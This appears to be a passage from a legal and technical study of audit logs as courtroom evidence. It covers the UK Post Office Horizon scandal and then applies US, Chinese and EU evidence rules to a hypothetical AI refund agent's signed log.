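The retailer could close most of the gaps in its refund log by recording more. The United Kingdom's Post Office had a much fuller record. Its Horizon computer system, which Fujitsu supplied and ran, kept a cryptographically sealed audit trail of what staff did at branch counters. Yet between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely on the basis of Horizon's branch accounts. Most were subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, and the Post Office prosecuted most of them itself. In 2024 the Westminster and Scottish parliaments passed Acts that quashed most of the convictions still standing.

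Many of the detailed findings on Horizon come from Bates v Post Office, a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters. Its *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) examines how reliable the system was, who could change its data and what records it kept. Fraser did not decide whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss, and the criminal convictions were outside the case.

### How a shortfall became evidence

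Horizon recorded each sale, bill payment and withdrawal, and calculated how much cash a branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

At the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the money. If there was less than the figure Horizon had calculated, the difference was a shortfall. A shortfall could arise because someone had taken or miscounted money, or because the opening figure, the list of transactions or the calculation was wrong.

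Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. Fraser explains that subpostmasters had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 at once, and could either pay a larger one or ask for time to pay. They could also ring a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of any dispute. The branch could not trade in the next period unless they completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. Some signed off accounts they knew did not match the cash in the branch, and prosecutors charged them with false accounting.

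Fraser concluded that nobody can criticise a subpostmaster for "accepting" an entry when they had no choice. The same reasoning applies to the approver field in an agent log, where a recorded approval means little if the system offered no practical way to refuse.

### The audit trail in Legacy Horizon

Evidence in the prosecutions came from two quite different systems. The original was rolled out from 1999 to 2002, according to *Horizon Integrity*, a report by Gareth Jenkins for a court case in October 2012. Every branch moved to its replacement, Horizon Online, between January and September 2010. Jenkins was a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the Post Office in several prosecutions, so his documents are a good guide to the design but not an independent account of how well the systems worked.

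The date of the alleged loss determines which system's records mattered. Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch, was tried in October 2010 over alleged losses from 2005 to 2008, so her case concerned the original system, which Fraser calls Legacy Horizon. A prosecution over a loss in 2012 would have concerned Horizon Online. Legacy Horizon was in use for most of the period from 1999 to 2015, so most of the prosecutions probably rested on its records, which had no digital signatures.

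Each Legacy Horizon counter stored its transactions on a hard disk and copied them to the other counters in the branch and to Fujitsu's data centres. It numbered its records in sequence, so a missing record should have left a gap. Each record also had a checksum, a short value computed from its contents. The checksum was good at catching accidental damage, but Jenkins concedes in *Database Security in Horizon Online* (2017) that a skilled person with access to a record outside the system's store could alter it and compute a new checksum.

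At the data centre, a program copied the records into audit files. Fujitsu's audit server then computed a secure checksum, called the seal, for each file and kept it separately. If anyone later changed the file, it would no longer match its seal. When the Post Office requested data, Fujitsu verified the seals and the individual checksums and looked for missing or duplicate record numbers.

Fujitsu kept two independent audit trails for each branch but used only one of them when it retrieved data. The early files no longer exist, so nobody can go back to the sealed record for someone convicted in 2003. Jenkins believed that Fujitsu had stopped deleting seven-year-old files in about 2014, which would mean that nothing from before about 2007 remained.

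### What Horizon Online added

Horizon Online kept transactions in a central database instead of on the counters. When a customer had finished, the counter sent the whole "basket" of transactions to the data centre, which stored either all of it or none. The entries in a basket, including the payment, had to add up to zero. Jenkins (2012), in *Horizon Online Data Integrity for Post Office Ltd*, describes how the system protected these messages:

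1. When a user logged on, the counter generated a new pair of keys and sent the public key to the data centre.
2. The data centre signed the log-on message, including that public key, with its own private key.
3. The counter used its private key to sign every later message destined for the audit trail, and numbered each message one higher than the last.
4. Each night, Fujitsu copied the day's messages into files and checked for missing or duplicate numbers. The audit system computed a hash of each file and stored it in a separate database of seals.
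5. When Fujitsu retrieved the data, it checked the seals, both kinds of signature and the numbering.

This design is close to what vendors now sell for AI agents, and better than some of those products. Its main weakness was that Fujitsu ran every part. Fujitsu supplied the counter software, held the data centre's key and stored the seals, and the design gave no outsider a checkpoint. Jenkins accepted that a "super user", someone with the highest level of access, could in theory replace a day's messages before the nightly sealing, but he thought this would be very difficult and that examining the access logs would almost certainly expose it.

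The seals used the MD5 hash function, and researchers had shown in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. But the failures Fraser found did not require anyone to forge a seal.

### The signatures did not cover the shortfall

Horizon Online stored the data from each basket in three places. One held the signed messages, another fed the Post Office's central accounting systems, and a third supplied the branch's reports and accounts. Fujitsu took its court evidence from the signed messages, but Horizon calculated the shortfall from the data in the third, which was unsigned.

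Jenkins argues that this didn't matter because all three sets came from the same messages, so anyone could in principle regenerate a report from the signed ones. But he states that Fujitsu had no tools to do this, or even to extract the opening cash and stock figures in readable form. Fujitsu did not normally include those figures in its litigation evidence. A court could therefore receive a verified list of transactions without the opening figures or an independent calculation of the result.

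Jenkins notes that the transaction audit would also omit failures, time-outs and retries, though a separate event log might record them. If the data centre did not respond within 30 seconds, the counter tried again. After repeated failures, it could force the user to log out and leave a recovery process to deal with the unfinished transactions later.

Such interruptions could cause errors in a branch's accounts. In August 2017, after the prosecutions had ended, a subpostmaster ordered £1,000.07 of Indonesian rupiah and £204.59 of Singapore dollars for one customer. The network timed out between the two orders. When the subpostmaster cancelled both, Horizon cancelled only the rupiah, and the branch was £204.59 short until the Post Office corrected the error in November. An investigator who had only the signed transactions would have had no record of the time-out.

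### What the High Court found about bugs

The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause of a shortfall. Fraser rejected this claim. He found that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the reliability of Horizon Online was questionable until a new version arrived in 2017. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts, and Fraser found more.

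Fujitsu staff knew about some of these bugs long before the case. In February 2006, one employee wrote that a problem had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks. Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to bugs, and they could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60.

The Post Office corrected many errors, issuing more than 100,000 "transaction corrections" a year from 2006. It issued most of them where Horizon's records disagreed with those of clients such as banks and the lottery operator, so it had a second set of records for part of its business. But its staff decided on each correction without involving the subpostmaster, and it kept no comprehensive record of how many challenges succeeded. Fraser also rejected the argument that a bug had no effect on a branch if the Post Office later corrected the discrepancy.

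### Remote access

Before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses gave written evidence that its staff could not insert transactions into a branch's Legacy Horizon accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said he had done so. The Fujitsu witnesses eventually accepted that he was right. Torstein Godeseth, Horizon's chief architect, confirmed that such an insertion would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

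This undermines an assurance in Jenkins's 2017 note, to which Godeseth had contributed. According to the note, any audit extract would clearly show that a transaction inserted at the data centre had the server's number instead of a counter's. Checking for the server's number identified insertions only when staff had used it.

Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. One access role let its holder do, in the experts' words, pretty much whatever they wanted. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Before 2009, Fujitsu kept no logs of what privileged users did, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when they logged on and off. Branch activity therefore had a much better audit trail than the people who could change the branch's accounts.

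Horizon Online's signatures could have given subpostmasters some protection, but only if someone recalculated a branch's accounts from the signed counter messages. Jenkins makes a good argument that if Fujitsu staff changed the data behind those accounts, the signed messages would stay the same, so the recalculation would expose the difference.

### Audit data that the Post Office seldom used

The Post Office usually relied on management data from other systems, such as Credence. Fraser found this data confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young warned that some users could change Credence reports, including ones that might serve as audit evidence, without a documented request, test or approval. Unlike the audit data, Credence also did not show which keys someone had pressed in the branch.

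At the Lepton branch in October 2012, a customer paid a £76.09 telephone bill with an £80 cash withdrawal and received £3.91 in change. Credence recorded the subpostmaster as having then reversed the bill payment, and the Post Office charged the branch £76.09. The subpostmaster paid but denied making the reversal, and brought in a forensic accountant. Jenkins then consulted the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

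The sealed record correctly showed what the more convenient one got wrong. Nobody would have checked it if a subpostmaster had not hired an accountant over £76.09.

The Post Office had to request audit data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds per request above an annual allowance. The Post Office's lawyers argued that consulting the data for every correction would be disproportionate. Fraser agreed about routine corrections but could find no good reason to avoid the data in a serious dispute. In criminal proceedings, he said, there was "without doubt" none. He called the data the best available evidence of what had happened in Horizon.

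### What a valid seal could not reveal

None of the failures below would normally have invalidated a seal, because they occurred before the sealing or affected data outside the sealed files. Anyone who examined the audit data properly would have found some of these failures.

| Failure | Would the full audit data have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| A Legacy Horizon report omitted payments and showed a £43,000 discrepancy at Dungannon in 1999 | Yes, because the underlying transactions were intact |
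| Horizon Online twice put withdrawn stamps worth £685 back into a branch's stock in 2010–11 | Probably, if someone had recalculated the accounts |
| Fujitsu staff changed the data behind a Horizon Online branch's accounts | Yes, if the signed messages were unchanged and someone compared them |
| Fujitsu staff inserted a Legacy Horizon transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's | Not reliably |
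| A replacement Legacy Horizon counter reused record numbers | Probably not from the data-centre copy |
| A Legacy Horizon touchscreen registered presses that nobody had made | No |

The check for missing records failed because record numbers were reused. When an engineer replaced a counter, the new one was supposed to copy all existing records from its neighbours before writing its own, but sometimes it started writing too early. If it had copied records only up to number 660, it numbered its next record 661, although another disk in the branch already held a different record 661. The system then did not copy the older record because its number was taken.

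Everyone had taken an unbroken sequence of numbers in the audit trail to mean that no transaction was missing. With this fault, an auditor would have found an unbroken sequence at the data centre even though a real transaction was missing from it. Fujitsu's entry on the fault listed 88 incident reports. Staff could recover the lost records only by inspecting the other disk.

The touchscreen fault was even harder to detect from records. In 2001 several branches reported "phantom transactions" that their staff had not entered. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw them happen. A Fujitsu investigator then asked a subpostmaster to leave a screen on overnight, and observed activity corresponding to screen presses when nobody was there. Fujitsu still closed the case as user error. Fraser rejected that conclusion and inferred a bug. A perfect record of every press would have made the subpostmaster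 look more at fault, since the machine could not distinguish false presses from real ones.

Data-entry mistakes also pass every integrity check. Branch staff used to copy lottery sales from the lottery operator's terminal into Horizon by hand. The resulting corrections were worth about £11.3 million in 2010 and £4.5 million in 2011, then fell below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic transfer. Fraser treated the manual process as a deficiency in Horizon rather than evidence that subpostmasters were careless.

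Fraser describes the audit data as a complete and accurate record of everything that occurred. That seems too generous, because he also found these bugs, as well as gaps and duplicates in the audit store. He was right that the Post Office should have used the data. But the data was more reliable for clearing a subpostmaster than for convicting one, because a recorded transaction might not have been the subpostmaster's own act.

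### The presumption that computers work

A seal can show that a record hasn't changed, but a prosecutor also needs the court to accept that the computer produced it correctly. English law used to require some proof of this. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly at the relevant times, unless any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

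Proving that a computer had been working properly did not require expert evidence. In R v Shephard (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. The witness needed only to be familiar with the computer's operation.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which the section did little to catch. It also thought compliance was becoming harder as systems grew more complex. Parliament repealed the section with effect from April 2000, early in Horizon's rollout.

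Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a machine was in working order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable. The prosecution formally still has to prove guilt, but a defendant who can't point to a fault may never get the court to examine the software. Scotland has its own law of evidence, so this history doesn't explain the Scottish convictions.

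### Two explanations of what went wrong

Critics of the presumption, including barristers and computer scientists, argue that it put the burden on the people least able to meet it. A subpostmaster knew that the accounts didn't balance, but Fujitsu held the error reports, the audit data and the details of who had remote access. Even in Bates, where the claimants had lawyers, an expert and court-ordered disclosure, Fujitsu did not hand over about 5,000 records of known errors until September 2019, months after the trial had ended. An individual defendant in a criminal court had little chance of obtaining them.

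The Ministry of Justice attributes the failure to investigation and disclosure. In its view, the presumption would have been rebutted if the Post Office and Fujitsu had looked for evidence of faults and disclosed what they had, as prosecutors' duties already required. The 2006 message about a problem affecting branches most weeks would have been obvious evidence to begin with.

In Hamilton (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a decision that partly supports each side. The court found the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to its conscience. But it also found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a proven loss, in effect leaving defendants to prove that no loss had occurred.

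The two explanations are more compatible than the political argument suggests. Non-disclosure was the more direct cause, because the evidence that would have defeated the presumption existed but defendants did not receive it. The presumption made non-disclosure easier, since a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a system works has less reason to ask about its faults.

Restoring section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. Fujitsu's witnesses told the High Court in writing that a form of remote access was impossible, and later had to correct themselves. Similar witnesses could well have testified, perhaps sincerely, that Horizon was working properly. A duty to disclose known errors and access logs, and to examine the audit data before charging anyone, would have helped defendants more.

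### Reform through court rules

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence and whether to change the presumption. Peers later debated an amendment on the question to the Victims and Courts Bill. Ministers preferred to deal with it through court rules, and the amendment's supporters withdrew it in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026.

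The work passed to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of mostly judges and lawyers that writes procedural rules for the criminal courts of England and Wales. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists rules to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), show that the conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003.

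Section 117 governs hearsay in business documents. Section 129 requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate when a machine's output depends on it. In a Horizon case, prosecutors would have to prove that the figures staff entered were correct. But section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated, so it offers much less protection against a program that mishandles correct figures.

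The Committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. This concern is reasonable because phone messages, camera footage and bank records appear in many trials. It approved the draft rules with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

The next set of rules did not include the draft. The Committee signed those rules at its following meeting, and its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), contain no item on computer evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October 2026, amend fifteen parts of the existing rules, but they leave Part 20, on hearsay, unchanged and do not address the reliability of computer evidence.

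Court rules may also be unable to remove the presumption of reliability. At the June meeting, the Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. If the same limit applies to the presumption, the Committee could require prosecutors to explain where a computer record came from and how they had checked it, but only Parliament or the higher courts could remove the presumption.

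## Signed records as evidence in American, Chinese and EU law

English courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, contain no such general presumption. A party that offers a machine's record has to show that the record is what the party says it is, although a written certificate can often replace a witness. China and the EU have attached legal presumptions to particular technologies, including blockchains and certain timestamps.

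### Getting the refund entry into a US federal court

A single $4,800 refund would be too small for federal court, where a contract dispute between companies from different states must exceed $75,000. Suppose the retailer sues the model's supplier over a year of mistaken refunds and offers the camera entry as an example. The retailer wants to prove that refunds-v14 was in force on 12 November, that the agent sent the refund call, and that a supervisor approved it.

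Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and the log entry plainly does. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value, but an ordinary business log would rarely pose that much risk.

The retailer then has to authenticate the entry. Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the entry is what the retailer says it is, the record that its harness wrote at 14:03. An engineer who runs the logging system could testify to this as a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). The retailer could also use Rule 901(b)(9), by offering evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

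Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been able to replace the engineer's testimony in court. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows certification of data copied from a device, storage medium or file, which the committee's official note says is usually done by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash. The committee thought parties were paying for witnesses to prove authenticity that the other side then didn't dispute. The certificate must contain what the witness would have had to say in court, and the retailer must give the supplier written notice and a chance to inspect the record beforehand.

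A hash match under Rule 902(14) shows only that the file in court matches the file that was on the retailer's server when someone copied it. If an employee rewrote the log in November and a technician copied it in March, the hashes would still match. To cover the months in between, the retailer would need a checkpoint from November, which the certificate could describe.

None of these rules requires a digital signature. The retailer could probably get an unsigned log admitted with the same engineer's statement. The signature and the checkpoint become useful if the supplier alleges that someone altered the entry, because they give the retailer a much better answer than its own assurance that its staff would not have done so.

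According to the committee note on Rule 902(13), a certificate for a spreadsheet establishes only that the output came from the computer, and the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable. In another example from the note, a certificate can authenticate a webpage containing a defamatory statement, but the defendant can still deny having posted the statement. Under the note on Rule 902(14), the same limit applies to files on a hard drive, and the opponent can still object on the basis of hearsay, relevance or a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses. The supplier could therefore accept the retailer's certificate and still argue that the purchase date was wrong.

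### Machine output and human statements

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a log entry can be hearsay only if a person, rather than a machine, made the assertion in it.

The leading case is United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015). A man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said he had still been in Mexico when Border Patrol agents arrested him near the border. An agent had recorded the location on a GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a pin at those coordinates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that neither the image nor the pin was hearsay. Google Earth had placed the pin automatically when someone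 entered the coordinates, so the pin was not a person's assertion. If someone had placed and labeled a marker by hand, the label would have been hearsay.

The court recognised that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them. It treated both as questions of authentication, which the defendant had not raised.

An agent's log mixes machine output with human statements, sometimes in the same field:

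| Part of the refund entry | Source | Hearsay if the retailer offers it as true? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, hashes and signature | The harness | No |
| Refund call and amount | The agent, through the harness | No |
| "Return within 30 days" | The language model | Probably not under the present rule |
| Approval at 14:03:15 | A button press that the harness recorded | No, as proof that someone gave permission; arguably yes, as proof that the supervisor had checked the date |
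| A typed note such as "checked the receipt", if the log had one | The supervisor | Yes |

The hearsay rule treats the model's reason oddly. If a shop assistant had written "return within 30 days", the retailer would need an exception to the rule before it could use the words to prove the date of sale. When a language model produces the same words, the rule doesn't apply, because no person has asserted anything. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts could then use the existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

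The federal committee responsible for these rules takes a different view. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), reasons that the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee therefore compares AI output to expert opinion and would test its reliability directly. Bellin's approach seems to fit a refund agent's one-line reason better, because that reason is an unsupported assertion and involves no scientific method.

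### Business records and weight

A court could still admit the supervisor's typed note under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian's testimony or a certificate can establish these conditions. The supplier can then try to show that the source of the information or the way the retailer prepared the record makes it untrustworthy.

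Most agent logs would easily meet the routine conditions. The supplier's best argument might be that a supervisor who had the request open for two seconds had no knowledge of the purchase date. The exception also doesn't usually cover what a customer told the retailer, because customers have no business duty to report accurately.

Logs kept mainly for lawsuits may also fail to qualify as business records. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as a record made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation rather than in running trains. A retailer that uses its refund log every day to reconcile payments faces little risk of this objection. But if a vendor advertises a log purely as courtroom proof, the opposing lawyer can quote the advertising to argue that the log was made for litigation.

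The log is easier to use against the company that kept it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a company's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing party offers it, and this includes an employee's statement about a matter within their job. If the supervisor had typed "didn't check, queue too long", the supplier could offer the note without meeting the conditions for business records.

Once the judge admits the entry, the jury decides how much weight to give it. The supplier can bring its own records, question the retailer's witnesses and ask why the entry lacks a purchase date. No rule requires the jury to believe a signed record over an unsigned one, or over a witness who contradicts it.

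### How judges have applied the accuracy test

Authentication normally concerns only whether a record is what its proponent says it is, but Rule 901(b)(9) also requires proof that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, examines how courts have used the rule. A search of two commercial databases for January 2020 to 1 April 2026 found only 19 federal opinions on authentication under it.

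Twelve of the cases were civil and seven criminal. The evidence included phone contents, bank data, GPS records and emails. Judges found it admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12 cases, and found in the other seven that it was or should have been excluded. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. More often, the judge mentioned the rule as a suitable method, or the opponent complained that nobody had used it. Thirteen opinions discussed a witness with knowledge, and the essay suggests that such a witness could usually authenticate the evidence instead.

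The sample omits oral rulings and rulings missing from both databases, so it can't show how often lawyers use the rule at trial. The individual cases are more useful to someone who needs to authenticate an agent log. In one, a federal court in New York declined to categorically admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages that prosecutors had offered with a certificate of authenticity, because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In another, a Mississippi court found that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that collected it.

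The retailer could make the same mistake. A certificate that every signature verifies and the hash chain is unbroken covers only what happened to the log after the harness wrote it. To meet Rule 902(13), someone would also have to certify that the harness records tool calls accurately. Nobody should be willing to certify that without qualification for a harness like SWE-agent, whose released version dropped tool calls.

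Courts differ in the proof of accuracy they require. According to the essay, they sometimes allow electronic evidence without an expert. One of its examples is an Eighth Circuit case involving evidence from an Apple AirTag. The witness had used the device to track missing mail but wasn't familiar with how it worked internally.

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks reliability doesn't belong in an authentication rule. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, agrees that the accuracy requirement is misplaced but worries about the side effects of removing it. The essay recommends keeping the rule for now, because without it lay witnesses could introduce a lot of computer data at trial with no check on its reliability. An AI agent's log is the kind of data that would benefit from that check.

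### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own attempt at a reliability rule concerned AI. Under the existing Rule 702, a party calling an expert witness must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliably applies reliable methods. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a police officer runs a facial recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works, because no expert is testifying.

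The first draft of Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. This evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule. The term "machine-generated" drew the most objections. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the term could cover geolocation data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others objected to the cost of experts, or found the rule too narrow because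 it applied only when a party acknowledged using AI. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but thought its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

The Justice Department opposed the rule outright. It argued in a letter that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new one would probably create problems "where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, telling the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

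Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to prove an AI system's reliability without an expert. Under the committee's revised draft, from its meeting on 7 May 2026, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The revision would also require notice to the other side. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and uses the definition of AI in a 2020 Act of Congress, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

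The advisory committee chose not to advance this draft. It agreed that the changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. It planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn first. Furman's report for the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, included Rule 707 for information only. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect, and the Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date.

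*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the planned October symposium as a chance to decide whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary. The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, and Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Bellin's abstract, which appeared on the day of the Boston meeting, already treats the federal proposal as one that did not survive public comment.

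### Would Rule 707 have covered an agent's log?

The proposed rule would mostly not have covered the log itself. Both drafts apply only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A cashier who testified "I refunded $4,800 at three minutes past two" would be describing an event, not giving an expert opinion, and the same is true of the harness's record of that refund. The first draft's scope was less clear because it used the words "machine-generated". According to the Texas Law Review essay, that draft covered electronic records if understanding how they were produced takes specialised knowledge, which might include a complicated agent log.

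The revised draft would more clearly leave most entries outside its scope. The refund agent fits the definition of artificial intelligence, since it makes decisions that move money. But ordinary software wrote the time, the arguments and the hashes. The model did write "return within 30 days", but comparing a sale date with a return date takes no expertise, so the draft probably wouldn't cover that field either.

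Suppose instead that the agent had refused the refund and logged "customer 93% likely to be committing fraud". If the retailer offered that figure to prove fraud, it would be relying on an AI system's inference from data, and it would need to show that the system makes such inferences reliably. A retailer might also have a language model read 10,000 entries and conclude that supervisors were approving refunds without looking at them. If the retailer offered that summary without an expert, the revised rule would clearly apply, even if every underlying entry verified. The models in Dai and colleagues' tests judged their own evidence so badly that a court would have good reason to ask for validation studies.

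Signed logs could also help a party satisfy Rule 707. In its draft note, the committee expects judges to review what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company with a complete, independently checked log could offer evidence on each point. The committee adds that a Rule 902(13) certificate would not be enough by itself, because it covers authenticity but not reliability.

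The companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), could affect logs more directly. It would apply to any item, including a document, that an opponent says generative AI fabricated. The opponent would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Brinsa points out that most of Capra's suggested grounds for suspicion, such as inconsistent timestamps and gaps in custody, concern a file's history rather than its appearance. An outside checkpoint would be strong evidence of that history.

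There is little sign so far that courts need the rule. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey covered photographs, video and audio, so it is weak evidence about forged business records, and it could not count fakes that nobody noticed.

### China's rules on blockchain records

A few legislatures have addressed part of this question by statute. A 2016 Vermont law presumes that a blockchain record is authentic if a qualified person's declaration accompanies it. The law also presumes that the record's date and its maker's identity are correct, but it expressly does not presume the "truthfulness, validity, or legal status" of the record's contents. China has applied a similar idea across a much larger court system.

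Huatai Yimei, a media company in Hangzhou, sued Daotong, a Shenzhen technology company, for copyright infringement after Daotong put a newspaper article on its website without permission. Chinese litigants would usually pay a notary to visit the page and certify its contents, but Huatai Yimei used an online evidence service called Baoquan. Baoquan's software opened the page automatically, saved a screenshot and the source code, and logged the steps it had taken. It then computed a hash of the whole package and recorded the hash on two public blockchains, Factom and Bitcoin.

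The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, accepted the evidence in June 2018 and awarded 4,000 yuan, about $600. The court considered whether Baoquan was independent of Huatai Yimei and had used a trustworthy method to capture the page, and whether the hash on the blockchains matched the files in court. It said judges should neither reject blockchain evidence for being new and complicated nor lower their standards because the technology makes tampering difficult.

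Baoquan captured the webpage itself as well as storing a hash. But most services that anchor agent logs to a blockchain receive only a hash of what the harness wrote, so a Chinese court that followed the Hangzhou reasoning would still have to examine how the retailer's harness produced the entry.

The Supreme People's Court issued rules for the country's internet courts that September. Article 11 tells judges to examine how a party generated, collected, stored and transmitted electronic data, including whether the computer system was secure and whether anyone had added, deleted or changed anything. The court must confirm that the data is authentic if electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, hash checks, blockchains or an evidence platform can prove it. The rule officially approved these technologies, but a party still had to show that they proved authenticity in its own case.

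The court's Online Litigation Rules, in force since 1 August 2021, are more precise and apply to courts throughout the country. Under Article 16, if a party has stored data on a blockchain and a technical check shows a match, a court may find that nobody altered the data after it was stored, unless the other side offers sufficient contrary evidence. The presumption does not cover changes made before storage.

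Article 17 covers doubts about what happened to the data after it was stored. If the opponent has reasonable grounds for an objection, the court considers whether the storage platform follows national rules and technical standards. It also considers whether the party offering the data has an interest in the platform and used technical means to interfere with the process. A retailer that kept its records on its own blockchain would therefore face questions about its interest in the platform that it would not face if it used an independent service.

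Article 18, the most useful of these provisions for agent logs, covers doubts about whether data was authentic before it was stored. Suppose the model's supplier says that the refund entry was already false when the retailer stored it. If the supplier offers evidence or explains its reasons, the court must examine the objection. It may require the retailer to prove that the data was authentic before storage, or to explain where it came from, how the system generated it and how the retailer kept it until then. If the retailer can do neither and no other evidence corroborates the entry, the court will not confirm its authenticity.

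The Chinese word for authenticity, *zhenshixing*, can also mean truthfulness, so an objection under Article 18 may cover more than an American objection to authentication. The supplier could point to the lens cap, and the retailer might have to explain how its lookup tool chose a date. Under Article 19, either side can ask the court to hear from someone with specialist knowledge.

Chinese courts can also accept such data without blockchain storage. The Supreme People's Court's general rules on civil evidence, as revised in 2019, let them accept electronic data that a business produced in its normal activities, that a neutral platform recorded and kept, or that counts against the party holding it. The retailer's ordinary log might qualify, unless the supplier had enough evidence to rebut it.

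### What eIDAS presumes

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which Regulation 2024/1183 amended, gives legal effect to "trust services" such as signatures and timestamps. It reserves the strongest effects for "qualified" services. Their providers must meet the Regulation's requirements, obtain qualified status from a national supervisory body and undergo an audit at least every two years. An ordinary company that generates its own keys is not a qualified provider, however good its cryptography.

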